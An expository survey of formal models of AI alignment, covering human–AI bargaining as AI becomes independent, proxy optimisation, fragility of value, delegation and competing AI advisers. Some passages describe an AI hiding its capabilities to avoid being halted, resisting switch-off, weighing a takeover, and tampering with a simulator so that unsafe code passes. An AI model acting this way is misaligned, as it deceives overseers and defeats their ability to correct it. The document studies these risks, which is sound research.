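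The values of α depend on the units in which we measure the two payoffs. If we multiplied the human payoff by ten, the lower bound of 0.80 would become 0.28, although the AI would treat humans the same way. But if the premise holds, the requirement approaches 1 whatever the units. The choice among standards of fair bargaining also makes little difference once the AI is mostly independent. Where θ was above 0.8, the median requirement was 0.96 or 0.97 under the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-gains solutions.

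An AI may also care about a measurable substitute for human welfare instead of welfare itself. Suppose it has an alignment of 0.98, but only half of the score it cares about follows the human payoff and the other half is constant. It then behaves like an AI with an alignment of 0.96. At a capability of 100 and with s = 4, this is below the lower bound (0.975 before rounding).

### The passage to independence

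Humans might see their leverage shrinking and stop AI development while they still can. Mohseni models this with two periods. After the first, humans can halt development, which preserves the current deal, or let the AI become more capable and bargain again. They halt if they expect the new deal to be worse for them.

In the worked example, the AI's capability rises from 2 to 100 and human productivity from 3 to 10. An AI with an alignment of 0.8 leaves humans all the resources in the first period, for a payoff of 0.95. To do as well in the second period, they would need 30 per cent of the resources. A fully independent AI with all the bargaining power would leave them that much only if its alignment were at least 0.995, so humans halt. Both sides would do better if humans got 40 per cent in the second period. The human payoff would be 0.98, and the AI would produce 60 units for its own goal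 instead of none.

This is again the problem of shifting power, with humans as the declining side. Mohseni varied the AI's later independence and bargaining power and counted how often humans would halt although a better deal for both existed:

| AI's alignment | Cases in which humans halt wastefully |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 43% |
| 0.998 or more | 0% |

Moderate alignment makes wasteful halts more common in this example, because it improves the first deal and gives humans more to lose.

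Mohseni proves that if the AI could bind itself to giving humans a share later, humans would halt only when no second-period deal was better for both than halting. The AI could do this by changing its own utility function so that it would keep the promise, if humans could verify the change. But the commitment has to hold even though the AI may later outthink whoever enforces it. The terms must also be negotiated, and humans can expect better ones if they settle them while they still have leverage.

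Humans must also know when to halt an AI, and a capable one may have reason to hide its abilities from them. Suppose humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, because they can't tell whether it is aligned. If being allowed to continue is worth 10 to the AI and tests would expose a deception 40 per cent of the time, it gains by hiding its abilities whenever doing so reduces its payoff by less than 6. An aligned AI has the same incentive, since it also expects humans to halt it. Finding that an AI has hidden its abilities would therefore be no evidence that it is misaligned. This result requires highly capable AIs to be rare enough that humans continue to trust low test scores. Researchers have already shown that language models can deliberately underperform on capability tests. Mohseni recommends that the decision to halt an AI should not depend on capability alone, because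 such a rule gives every capable AI a reason to hide its abilities.

### Assumptions, replies and examples from biology

The theorems show that the human share depends partly on what the AI would lose in a conflict, and that it never rises when the AI becomes more independent, when its bargaining position strengthens or when humans would lose more. Mohseni assumes rather than proves that growing capability will bring about these last three changes and shrink the losses humans can inflict relative to the AI's output.

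In Mohseni's illustrative path, all these changes happen together. Humans need a third of the resources, so a deal that benefits both sides remains possible until the AI's independence reaches 0.67. But humans fall below their baseline when the AI's independence is only about 0.34, because its bargaining power has been rising too. The path is not a forecast. To become fully independent, AI would have to do all the work that humans do, and robots would have to run the whole supply chain for computing. If new tasks for humans kept appearing, AI might never stop depending on humans.

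Some very unequal partners in biology stay together, but this may depend on the stronger one still needing the weaker. Mitochondria, the structures that supply most complex cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria and have survived inside their hosts for well over a billion years. Most of their genes have moved to the host's nucleus, which gave the host control over them, and they survive because the host needs what they do. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after it acquired another way to do the one job it still needed it for. Similarly, the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work.

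Domesticated species can also persist because the stronger partner controls their breeding and care. Mohseni notes that humans could survive alongside AI on such terms, but people who hope for a lasting partnership want to avoid this. The comparison with horses is imperfect. A fall in their number does not mean that each horse lives worse, and biologists measure benefit by reproduction, while Mohseni measures it by payoff. Unlike humans, horses also could not negotiate, own property or plan for the tractor. Still, the examples show that a long and productive partnership does not protect the weaker side once the stronger one stops needing it.

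With growth, supporting humans might take so little of an AI's resources that it would hardly notice. Mohseni agrees that this lowers the alignment required, as the constant 0.73 shows. But some alignment is still required, because an AI that cares nothing for humans and has a use for every unit of resources loses something by leaving them any. Whether the share humans need will shrink fast enough is an empirical question that the model can't be used to settle. Mohseni doubts it will, since people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts only up to a point.

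Matthew Barnett similarly argues that AI systems with bounded goals would have little reason to harm humans who are so easily satisfied. Mohseni accepts this for humans who care only about consumption, but humans may also want to be able to correct the AI. If no amount of consumption would make up for losing that ability, an AI with all the bargaining power must care about humans to some degree before it will accept correction. This degree of care, or alignment, must be higher when oversight is more effective. Suppose humans give half their weight to control and the AI has fully achieved its goal. If control gives humans a 10 per cent chance of correcting the AI, its alignment must be at least 0.17. If the chance is 50 per cent, its alignment must be at least 0.50.

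An AI that no longer needed humans might leave them alone. If it could get what it wanted without taking anything of theirs, they would keep their baseline when bargaining failed. Mohseni agrees, and this limits the argument considerably. The proof shows only that the partnership ends once the AI neither needs humans nor cares about them. To conclude that humans are then worse off than before, we must also assume that the AI wants resources humans use. An AI could take these without violence by outbidding people for land and energy, as in the example of the cleaner.

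The last reply is that institutions could protect humans whatever the AI wants. If AI remains a tool, the stronger party is whoever controls it, and other people depend on how much the controllers care about them. If AI systems have goals of their own, legal rights to trade and own property keep the peace only while the systems gain more from trade than from breaking the law, which will no longer be the case once they stop depending on humans. After that, the law would need an enforcer to bind them. Mohseni argues that the enforcer would have to be either another AI, whose own concern for humans would then matter, or a constraint inside the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. Neither is sure to last, because versions of an AI that care less about humans may spread faster than those that care more.

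But an AI could be constrained without being aligned in the sense of Mohseni's model, where α is the weight an AI gives to human welfare. An AI with an α of 0 could still refuse on principle to take what belongs to others, however much it would gain. People who owned enough to live on could then keep what they had. The principle wouldn't help people who owned nothing, and owners would also need it to cover indirect harms, such as pollution or a shortage of food.

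## What an AI given discretion does to interests it does not share

Mohseni's model mostly assumes that an AI knows what human welfare is and differs from people only in how much it cares about it. In practice, people who hand decisions to an AI can rarely describe everything they want. An AI with discretion, meaning authority to choose among actions without asking each time, therefore works from an incomplete description, and its principal, the person or group it acts for, has to worry about whatever the description omits.

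### Interests the objective omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) represent the world as a list of attributes and assume people want more of each. Limited shared resources prevent all the attributes from being high at once, and each attribute has a minimum value. The AI's objective, called a proxy, includes only some of the attributes. The AI is indifferent to the others, so it has no reason to spend resources on them.

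Their main example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four scores. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts with scores of 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, and no score can fall below 0. The designers tell the AI to maximise the sum of the first two scores, which are easier to measure. If it raises those two equally and takes equally from the other two, this happens:

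| First two scores (each) | Last two scores (each) | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.1 |

At first the AI does what its designers hoped, because the site can gain a lot of revenue and engagement by giving up a little diversity and well-being. The total peaks at 20, the highest the limit allows. After that, each further gain in the proxy lowers the total. In the last step the AI gives up 2 points of diversity and well-being to raise the proxy by 0.14.

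Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem generalises the last row. If the AI's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its floor. Otherwise, the AI could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes, so the state would not be final.

How much harm this does depends on how low the floors are. The second theorem gives the condition under which the harm has no limit, called compactness. Roughly, it means that for any level of value you choose, a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or leaves value below that level. If this condition holds, then for every incomplete proxy and every level of value, complete optimisation pushes the true value down to that level or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If it does not hold, the result fails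 for at least one incomplete proxy.

An example from Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, shows how this works. People value happiness, x, and beauty, y, equally, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. An AI that maximises only happiness drives beauty to its floor:

| Floor for beauty | Final happiness | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

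The AI gives up the last 90 points of beauty for almost no gain in happiness, because its objective gives beauty no weight. In another of Neth's examples, people value y twice as much as x, and one unit of x can always be traded for one unit of y. An AI that maximises y then makes people better off however far x falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical assumptions, diminishing returns are enough to satisfy their condition, provided the value people get from each extra unit of resources falls towards zero as an attribute grows.

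Neth makes two criticisms of the second theorem. The theorem shows that optimisation would be very harmful if the floors were low, but they may not be. A website that started with scores of 10, 0, 0 and 0 would gain from the AI's work, since its total would rise from 10 to 14.1. The theorem's condition also excludes any limit on how bad things can get, but a proxy can fail even with such a limit. Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor now and every possible world in which that attribute is at its floor is worse than the present one. Complete optimisation then leaves people worse off than doing nothing. It can also leave them worse off when Actual Balance fails, as with the website at its starting total of 16. That website fails the condition because a site with no diversity and 5.8 on each of the other scores would total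 17.3.

### Limiting the change and updating the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to forbid the AI to change any attribute that the proxy omits, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. On the website, this would prevent the AI from doing anything, because diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units, and scores of 1 and 1 on the proxy's two attributes are the best use of the other 2. The designers would also need a way to protect attributes that they could not list.

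The other remedy is for people to update the objective regularly or switch the AI off. At each update, the proxy should contain the attributes for which an extra unit of resources currently does the most good. On the website, these are revenue and engagement until all four scores reach 5. The designers should then stop the AI. This works if the AI wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If it might destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, the only policy that guarantees no loss is to switch it off immediately.

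Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the remedies leads to the best possible state if the proxy always contains the attribute for which extra resources do the most good and the one for which they do the least, and the AI holds all the others fixed. In the website example, the AI first changes one pair of scores from 1 and 7 to 5 and 5, which raises the total to 18. It then does the same with the other pair, which raises the total to 20.

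Neth replies that people who could measure how much every attribute matters would have little need for a proxy. A less demanding policy is to stop the AI whenever things get worse, because people need only notice the direction of change. But the harm may appear late or have a cause other than the AI, and the AI may have an incentive to resist being switched off, as in Saklakov's model.

People can also limit how hard the AI optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that even a proxy containing very little information about what people want can improve on the status quo if the AI pursues it only weakly. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law. The website, for example, would benefit from an AI that stopped halfway, but its designers would have to know where that point was.

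### Valuing the right things in the wrong proportions

An AI might value every attribute that people value but weigh them differently. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any outcome on the Pareto frontier, some AI of this kind would steer towards it. A restaurant's AI that values the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction could therefore serve as many meals as possible and leave nobody satisfied. The website's AI could put everything into one attribute, for a total of 10.

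However, the proportions may have to be very wrong for this to happen. If the website's AI gives revenue and engagement twice the weight of diversity and well-being, it settles on scores of 6.3, 6.3, 3.2 and 3.2, which total 19.0, only 5 per cent below the best total. The site would end up worse off than it began only if the AI weighed revenue and engagement more than seven times as heavily as the other two.

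Cross and colleagues also argue that testing an AI's values before deployment may not rule out disaster. In one example, an AI controls two railway switches. Its values match human values for three of the four possible settings, but it gives the highest score to the fourth, in which two trains crash, so it will choose the crash. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and one such error is enough to cause disaster. They prove that in a world that varies continuously, any test that tolerates some error will pass some disastrous values. These could match human values everywhere except in a tiny region around the worst outcome. The proof shows only that such values exist, and they caution that training may be unlikely to produce them.

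Marklund and colleagues measure the difficulty in bits of information. In their simplest model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, learning about one outcome teaches the AI nothing about any other, and any outcome may turn out to be unattainable. The objective therefore has to identify many safe outcomes, so that at least one is attainable. Suppose 1 outcome in 1,000 is safe and each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. To lead to a safe outcome 90 per cent of the time, an objective must contain at least 8.5 billion bits, or about a gigabyte, of information about what people want.

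That would be a lot for people to supply through deliberate judgements, though not obviously impossible. Marklund and colleagues consider the real requirement prohibitive, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes and the AI might need millions or billions of such descriptions. Their argument depends on how well an AI can generalise from some outcomes to others, which they analyse only in special cases.

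In one model, an incompetent AI is harmless because causing a disaster takes skill. The example is a hypothetical AI that runs the software for a power grid and earns rewards for avoiding outages and passing simulated tests. A capable AI in that role could loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that its code still passed.

A small mistake in a reward can completely change what an AI does. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that gets a large reward for reaching its goal but must then wait a long time before it can reach the goal again. If its designers mistakenly give it a twentieth of that reward for every step it spends at a preparatory stage, it earns more by staying there and never pursues the goal.

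### When small differences in values matter

The effect of caring a little about humans depends on how quickly the value of extra resources diminishes. Suppose an AI divides one unit of resources between humans, who get x, and its own project. It gives human interests a weight of 0.1 and its project a weight of 0.9. If value is linear in resources, the AI maximises

0.1x + 0.9(1 − x).

Moving resources to humans always loses nine times as much as it gains, so they get nothing. If value is logarithmic, so that each doubling of resources adds the same amount, the AI maximises

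0.1 ln x + 0.9 ln(1 − x).

At the best division, a slightly larger human share gains as much as it loses, so 0.1/x = 0.9/(1 − x) and humans get 10 per cent. The square root lies between the two:

| Weight on human interests | Human share, linear | Human share, square root | Human share, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 1.2% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 31% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 69% | 60% |

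In the linear case, the weight an AI gives to human interests matters only if it crosses one half. An AI with a weight of 0.49 would leave humans nothing, while one with a weight of 0.51 would leave them everything. With logarithmic value, the same two AIs would leave humans 49 and 51 per cent.

The split also depends on which interests have diminishing returns. Suppose the AI has 100 units to divide. If the value of human resources and the value of the AI's project are both logarithmic, humans get 10 units. If only the value of human resources is logarithmic and the project's value is linear, humans get 0.11 units, and this amount stays the same as the AI's resources grow. If only the project's value is logarithmic, the AI keeps 9 units and leaves humans 91. An AI whose own goal has diminishing returns can therefore leave humans most of the resources even if it cares little about them. If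 its goal is linear, the human share shrinks as its resources grow, as in Mohseni's model.

The logarithm exaggerates the AI's generosity in one respect, because it makes leaving humans nothing infinitely bad. If the value of resources to each side is ln(1 + resources) instead, an AI with a weight of 0.1 leaves humans nothing when it has 8 units or fewer, and 9.2 units when it has 100.

### Does strong optimisation magnify small differences?

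In 2009 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile, so a powerful optimiser pursuing a slightly altered version of our values could produce a world with almost nothing we care about. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined a more general claim, that if any two agents' values differ slightly, a world that one of them optimises intensely will be poor by the other's standards. In ordinary conditions agents with different values often favour the same things, just as revenue and total value rose together when the website began to change. Strong optimisation leads to unusual conditions in which the agents' preferences diverge.

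Whether the claim is true depends on what "slightly" means. Suppose two agents score every outcome between 0 and 1, and their scores for any outcome differ by at most 0.01. Let F be the first agent's favourite outcome and G the second's. The second agent scores G at least as high as F. The first agent's scores for F and G are each within 0.01 of the second's, so it scores G at most 0.02 below F. The first agent therefore loses at most 0.02, however powerfully the second optimises.

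The railway AI's values are close to human values in a different sense. They match exactly in three cases out of four, but in the fourth they differ by the full length of the scale. Strong optimisation is dangerous when values agree almost everywhere but differ greatly somewhere, because it leads to the cases where they differ. This is a serious problem for AI, since training and testing mostly cover familiar situations. It does not follow that every small difference in values is dangerous. *Formalizing the fragility of values* observes that small changes usually have small effects, though adding a minus sign is also a small change and would make an AI seek the worst outcome.

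Agents can also behave very differently while losing little from each other's choices. Suppose one AI values gold 1 per cent more than silver, another values silver 1 per cent more than gold, and both value each metal in proportion to its quantity. Each would spend everything on its favourite metal, but would consider the other's hoard about 99 per cent as good as its own. People who wanted some of both metals would lose much more from either AI's choice.

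*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) formulates a stronger claim, "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", which conjectures that virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* distinguishes two readings: either every misspecified goal becomes dangerous at some level of optimisation, or a single level is dangerous for all of them. We can infer little about any actual AI from the first reading, because the dangerous level for its goal might be far beyond its abilities. The website's AI, for example, does net harm only when its proxy passes 14 out of a possible 14.14. Still, the risk grows with ability because, as *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) points out, more capable models can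 exploit subtler gaps in a proxy.

If slight differences in values made an agent dangerous, people would also have to fear each other. In the discussion *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, one commenter objects that this fragility argument would make population growth bad for everyone already alive, since it adds people with different values and reduces everyone's share of power. Yet a person may be richer in a world of 8 billion people than in one of 800 million, because more people means more trade and innovation. Another commenter replies that ordinary life involves no extreme optimisation. People want many of the same things, such as air to breathe, and most care about each other to some extent. The fragility argument applies to a person or AI that controls everything and no longer needs others. The population example doesn't settle that case, but it shows that adding agents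 with different values need not make anyone worse off while power remains dispersed.

Carlsmith notes that fragility can apply to the AI's values as well as ours. An AI whose values differ from ours may consider a future under human control almost worthless, and so have more to gain from a takeover. Suppose it can have a tenth of all resources peacefully, or attempt a takeover that gives it everything if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If it values resources linearly, it gains by trying when its chance of success is above 10 per cent. If value grows with the square root of resources, the chance must be above 32 per cent. If a tenth of the resources already gives it 90 per cent of the value of having them all, the chance must be above 90 per cent. Diminishing returns therefore make an AI less inclined to attempt a takeover, as well as more generous after one.

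### Delegating to an agent that knows more

A principal may gain by giving discretion to an agent with different aims if the agent knows more than she does. In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A well-informed agent may have real authority even if the principal has the right to overrule it, because she doesn't know enough to tell when she should. If she gives it formal authority too, it has more reason to gather information, but she can no longer stop it when their interests conflict. Delegation is therefore most attractive when the agent is well informed and wants roughly what she wants.

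In 2002 Wouter Dessein compared delegating a decision with asking the agent for advice. Suppose the best quantity for a shop to order is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The agent knows this quantity but always wants to order 10 more, and the principal's loss is the square of the error:

| Arrangement | Principal's average loss |
|---|---|
| Decide alone and order 50 | 833 |
| Ask for advice, then decide | 308 |
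| Delegate | 100 |

Advice does worse than delegation because the agent would exaggerate. If the principal believed whatever number it reported, it would add 10 to the best quantity. It can credibly tell her, at most, whether the best quantity is above or below 30. She then orders 65 if it is above and 15 if it is below. When the best quantity is exactly 30, the agent wants 40, which is midway between the two orders, so it has no reason to lie. Delegating gives her a constant error of 10 but uses everything the agent knows. Delegating remains better for her than deciding alone until the agent's bias reaches about 29.

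This calculation assumes that the principal knows the bias. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, object that this is unrealistic for AI systems. Uncertainty about the bias can reverse the answer. If the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 50, its average is 25, which is below the threshold of 29, but the average loss from delegating is 1,250, so the principal should decide alone.

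Herrmann and colleagues also give an example in which the agent's knowledge almost makes up for its bias. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed and get 0. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob learns one of the values that the box does not contain, but he also gets a private gain of 4 or loss of 3 from opening it, with equal probability. If he decides for her, she gets 1.92 on average. Without his private interest she would get 2.33, so his information raises her average by 0.33 and his bias lowers it by 0.42.

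### Delegating every decision or only some

Herrmann and colleagues distinguish letting an agent make every possible decision from letting it make decisions of a particular kind. Even if the agent shares the principal's values, she should delegate everything only if she totally trusts its judgement, meaning that whenever she learns that it expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she expects the same.

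If the agent's values may differ from those of the person delegating to it, she must also agree with its preferences. Herrmann and colleagues prove, under some structural assumptions, that she can rationally delegate every decision only if she would rank all actions as the agent does after learning exactly what it believes and wants. Suppose she would still strictly prefer one action and the agent another. She might then face a choice between just those two, with nothing at stake in any other circumstances, and she would lose by delegating it. So she needs near-perfect alignment to delegate every possible decision, but not to delegate particular kinds of decision, where the disagreement may never arise or may do less harm than the agent's knowledge does good.

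Their simplest example has two bets on which of two equally likely states, a or b, is true. The first pays the principal 1 in state a and −1 in state b, and the second pays the reverse. If she decides alone, either bet is worth 0 on average. The agent assigns a probability of 80 per cent to state a when a is true, and 90 per cent to state b when b is true. So if it wants what she wants, it always picks the winning bet and she gets 1.

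Suppose the agent also gets a private bonus for choosing the first bet. In state b, it expects that bet to pay −0.8 and the second to pay 0.8. Even a bonus of 1.5 doesn't change its choice, because it still expects more from the second bet. Once the bonus exceeds 1.6, the agent chooses the first bet in both states, and the principal's average payoff drops from 1 to 0. (If the bonus were for the second bet, the threshold would be 1.2, because the agent is less sure when the state is a.) A principal who sees the agent choose perfectly therefore can't tell whether it has no private interest in the bet or one just below the threshold.

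The better informed the agent is, the larger the bonus needed to make it betray the principal. If the agent were certain of the state, the threshold would be 2. If it gave the true state a probability of only 60 per cent, the threshold would be 0.4. In this game, delegating is also never worse for the principal, on average, than deciding alone.

That safety disappears if the agent has wider reach, meaning options that she lacks. Suppose only the agent can take a third option, which costs her 10 in either state but gives the agent a private benefit. If the agent counts her losses in full, it takes this option only when the benefit exceeds 10.6 in state a or 10.8 in state b. But she may not know how large the benefit is. If there is a probability q that the agent will take the harmful option, and otherwise it picks the winning bet, delegating is worth

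(1 − q) − 10q = 1 − 11q.

She should delegate only if q is below about 9 per cent. If she would lose 1,000 from the harmful option, q must be below 0.1 per cent. Even if the agent's aims and its accuracy about the bet are the same as before, its new option means she needs much stronger evidence about those aims.

Delegating can also be better when the delegate has more options. Herrmann and colleagues imagine a version in which Alice has access to three boxes and Bob to those three and two better ones. Each is given one of their available boxes at random and opens it if its average payoff is not negative. Alice gets 0.67 on average by herself and 1.9 through Bob, so she gains by employing him even if he keeps 1 for himself each time.

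How much discretion to give an AI therefore depends on the task as well as on the AI. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends stricter controls where mistakes are serious, hard to detect or impossible to undo. For example, drafting an email is easy to reverse, but sending it or deleting a database is not. If a task is repeatable and low-stakes, a principal can learn from experience whether delegating it is worthwhile.

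An agent's track record is a poor guide to its risk of causing rare disasters. Suppose an agent almost always picks the winning bet, but once in every 500 decisions picks the option that loses 1,000. The principal then loses about 1 per decision on average, whereas she would have broken even by deciding alone. Yet the agent has an 82 per cent chance of making its first 100 decisions without a harmful choice.

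## Several AIs with different aims

A principal who cannot verify the aims of any one AI might consult several. If their aims differ from hers in different ways, one AI may have a reason to correct what another tells her. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that she can then sometimes do almost as well as with a perfectly aligned AI, even if none of them shares her aims.

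### Two advisers with opposite biases

Suppose a doctor must prescribe drug A or drug B. Half her patients need A and half need B, but she cannot tell which. The right drug is worth 6 to her and the wrong one 4. She can consult two AIs, one from the maker of each drug. Both care about the patients as she does, but each also gains 3 when she prescribes its maker's drug and loses 3 when she prescribes the other:

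| Patient needs, doctor prescribes | Doctor | Maker A's AI | Maker B's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A, A** | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| **A, B** | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| **B, A** | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| **B, B** | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Each AI prefers its maker's drug for every patient, so neither is a good adviser alone. But their biases cancel out, because in every row the doctor's utility is the average of the two AIs' utilities.

Suppose each company fixes in advance how its AI will answer, and the doctor tries both and then relies on the one that serves her better. If each AI always recommended its maker's drug, she would get 5 on average from either, which is no better than guessing. If she settled on maker A's AI, maker B's AI would get only 2. If maker B's AI gave honest advice instead, she would rely on it, and it would get 6.

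The same argument rules out every other arrangement that leaves the doctor with less than 6. The AIs' average payoff always equals hers, so at least one of them would also get less than 6, and it could get 6 by being honest. So in equilibrium, the doctor prescribes the right drug to every patient.

### Three theorems

Collina and colleagues generalise this to any number of AIs. They put all utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that some weighted average of the AIs' utilities, plus a constant, is within ε of the user's utility for every action and every state of the world. They call this approximate market alignment. The user doesn't need to know the weights. Each of their three main theorems holds in every equilibrium among the AIs:

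| How the user consults the AIs | Further assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| **Talks to all of them and responds as well as possible** | A perfectly aligned AI could teach her the best action | At most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned AI |
| **Talks to all of them, reports her beliefs honestly, and favours better actions without always choosing the best** | Her information and the AIs' are substitutes, so that learning one helps less if she already has the other | At most 2ε worse than with all the information, plus losses from imperfect learning and choice |
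| **Tries them all and then relies on the best one** | None | At most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned AI |

If the weighted average is always within 0.05 of the user's utility, she loses at most 0.1 under the first and third theorems. The bound is twice the error because the average may overstate her utility in equilibrium and understate it under honest advice.

The second theorem describes a more realistic user, but its guarantee is very weak for conversations of ordinary length. Even with two actions and an ε of 0, the formula guarantees a loss below 0.2 only if the conversation lasts more than 10^24 rounds. This is a worst-case bound, so the loss in real conversations might be far lower.

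The AIs must also respond to each other, as another example from the paper shows. A judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and two-thirds of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor always prefers a conviction and the defence lawyer always prefers an acquittal, but their utilities add up to the judge's. Suppose each chooses what to reveal while ignoring the other. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer describes every innocent defendant and half the guilty ones as innocent, which is just accurate enough for the judge to acquit everyone described that way. The judge then averages 1.67, the same as by convicting everybody, but would average 2 if told the full truth.

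### Whether real AIs would balance out

Drug companies could satisfy the condition because one company's sale is another's loss. Collina and colleagues also consider developers who all try to match the user's utility but make random errors. With 10 actions and 10 states, 415 such AIs are enough for a 95 per cent chance that their plain average is within 0.1 of the user's utility for every combination of action and state. This assumes that the errors are independent, which is doubtful if developers train on similar data with similar methods.

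To test the condition, the researchers had a language model score 1,000 moral scenarios, using one prompt to represent the user and 100 rewordings of it to represent imperfect AIs. The best weighted average of the rewordings had 52 per cent less error than the best single rewording. In a similar test with films, which used real viewers' average ratings as the target, it had 71 per cent less error. A plain average of the film scores did worse than the best single rewording. The researchers also compared nine language models with people's answers to opinion surveys, and a weighted combination of the models came closer to individual people than any one model did.

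These results support the idea that a group of AIs can together match a person better than any one of them does. But the tests measured average error, which can be small even when the error is large in a few cases. All the rewordings also ran on the same model, so they probably shared its biases. In the moral test, that model also played the user.

In separate simulations, Collina and colleagues computed the equilibria of small games with up to six AIs. In each game, the user relied on the best AI. Even in her worst equilibrium, she did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and usually better. Adding a second AI often improved her outcome greatly.

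### Shared biases, collusion and AIs that act

Competition does not correct a bias that all the AIs share. Suppose the doctor must decide whether to treat each patient, and 60 per cent need treatment. A correct decision is again worth 6 to her and a wrong one 4, but now each AI gets her payoff plus 3 when she treats a patient and minus 3 when she does not. If both AIs always recommend treatment, she gets an average of 5.2 and each of them gets 8.2. If one became honest, she would follow its advice, but its own payoff would drop to 6.6, so neither has a reason to change. Adding more AIs with the same bias would make no difference. Honest advice from both would also be an equilibrium, since she could ignore one that stopped being honest, but the AIs have no reason to switch to it.

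The theorems also assume that the AIs choose their strategies separately. In the example with two drugs, the makers could not both gain from collusion, even if they could compensate each other. If both AIs always recommended drug A, maker A's side would gain 2 compared with honest advice and maker B's would lose 4. Now suppose maker A's AI gains or loses 6 depending on the prescription, and maker B's only 2. The doctor's utility is still a weighted average of theirs, with weights of one-quarter and three-quarters, so separate AIs would still give her what she needs. But if both always recommended drug A, maker A's side would gain 5 and maker B's would lose 3. If these payoffs are in money, a payment of 4 from A to B would leave both makers better off and patients worse off.

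A large number of AIs may also amount to only a few independent parties. Mohseni points out that copies of one model, or AIs run by one developer, may bargain as a single party.

An honest rival can counteract a biased adviser only because the doctor makes the final decision. If maker A's AI could write prescriptions itself, it would prescribe drug A to everybody and get 8, whatever the other AI told the doctor. The theorems therefore support consulting several AIs more than they support letting any of them decide.

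Even for advice, the model makes strong assumptions. The user must draw the right conclusions from everything the AIs tell her, and the AIs must reach an equilibrium that may be very hard to compute. The companies must also commit to fixed rules for conversation, which Collina and colleagues think is reasonable for today's AI models but may become less so as AIs change over time.

The original model has a single user, or many users who all want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends it to users with different utilities. If companies can commit to different conversation rules for different users, and a related condition holds across the market, every user gets the benefits of a fully aligned model in every equilibrium. But this result does not establish what happens when different users' AIs act and affect one another.

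### When each person has an agent

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies several people who each delegate their decisions to their own agent. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6 to a car, and a coast road, worth 2. Congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 if both take the motorway and by 2 if both take the coast road. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. If one had taken the coast road, their total would have been 8 instead of 6.

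This is a failure of cooperation between the agents. A failure of control occurs between an agent and its own principal, for example if a car takes the motorway although its passenger prefers the view of the sea. Either kind of failure can come from poor alignment or from lack of ability, which gives four things to measure, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | How closely the agent's preferences match its principal's | How close the agent comes to its best reply, on a scale from its worst reply to its best |
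| **Cooperation** | How closely each agent's preferences match the interests of all the agents together | How far the agents improve on their worst equilibrium, as a fraction of the possible improvement |

To compare preferences, the researchers first put each utility function on a standard scale. In the version they use in their experiments, an agent's alignment with its principal depends only on the correlation between their utilities. Alignment is 1 for identical preferences, 0 for opposite ones and about 0.29 for unrelated ones.

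Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfect control can be almost worthless without cooperation. Their example is an extreme prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs such as these:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 99, 99 | 0, 100 |
| **Defect** | 100, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two people each send an agent to play for them, and each agent wants exactly what its person wants and makes no mistakes. Both agents defect, and each person gets 1 instead of 99. Neither person could do better by switching to a more loyal or more intelligent agent, unless it was also better at reaching agreements with the other agent.

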